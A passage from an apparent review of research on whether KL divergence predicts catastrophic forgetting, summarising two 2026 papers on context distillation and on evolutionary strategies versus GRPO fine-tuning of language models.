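Direct tests of the law outside the original study give mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares several ways of teaching a model new facts. In both models tested, per-token KL on the training data correlated moderately and positively with forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on the other. Each correlation is based on only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

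*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolutionary strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that earn more reward. The paper trains models on Countdown with each method and uses accuracy on HellaSwag to measure forgetting. HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL grew with evolutionary strategies, but stayed stable over a wide range of KL with GRPO. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, by contrast, the same KL came with the same amount of forgetting, whichever training method was used.
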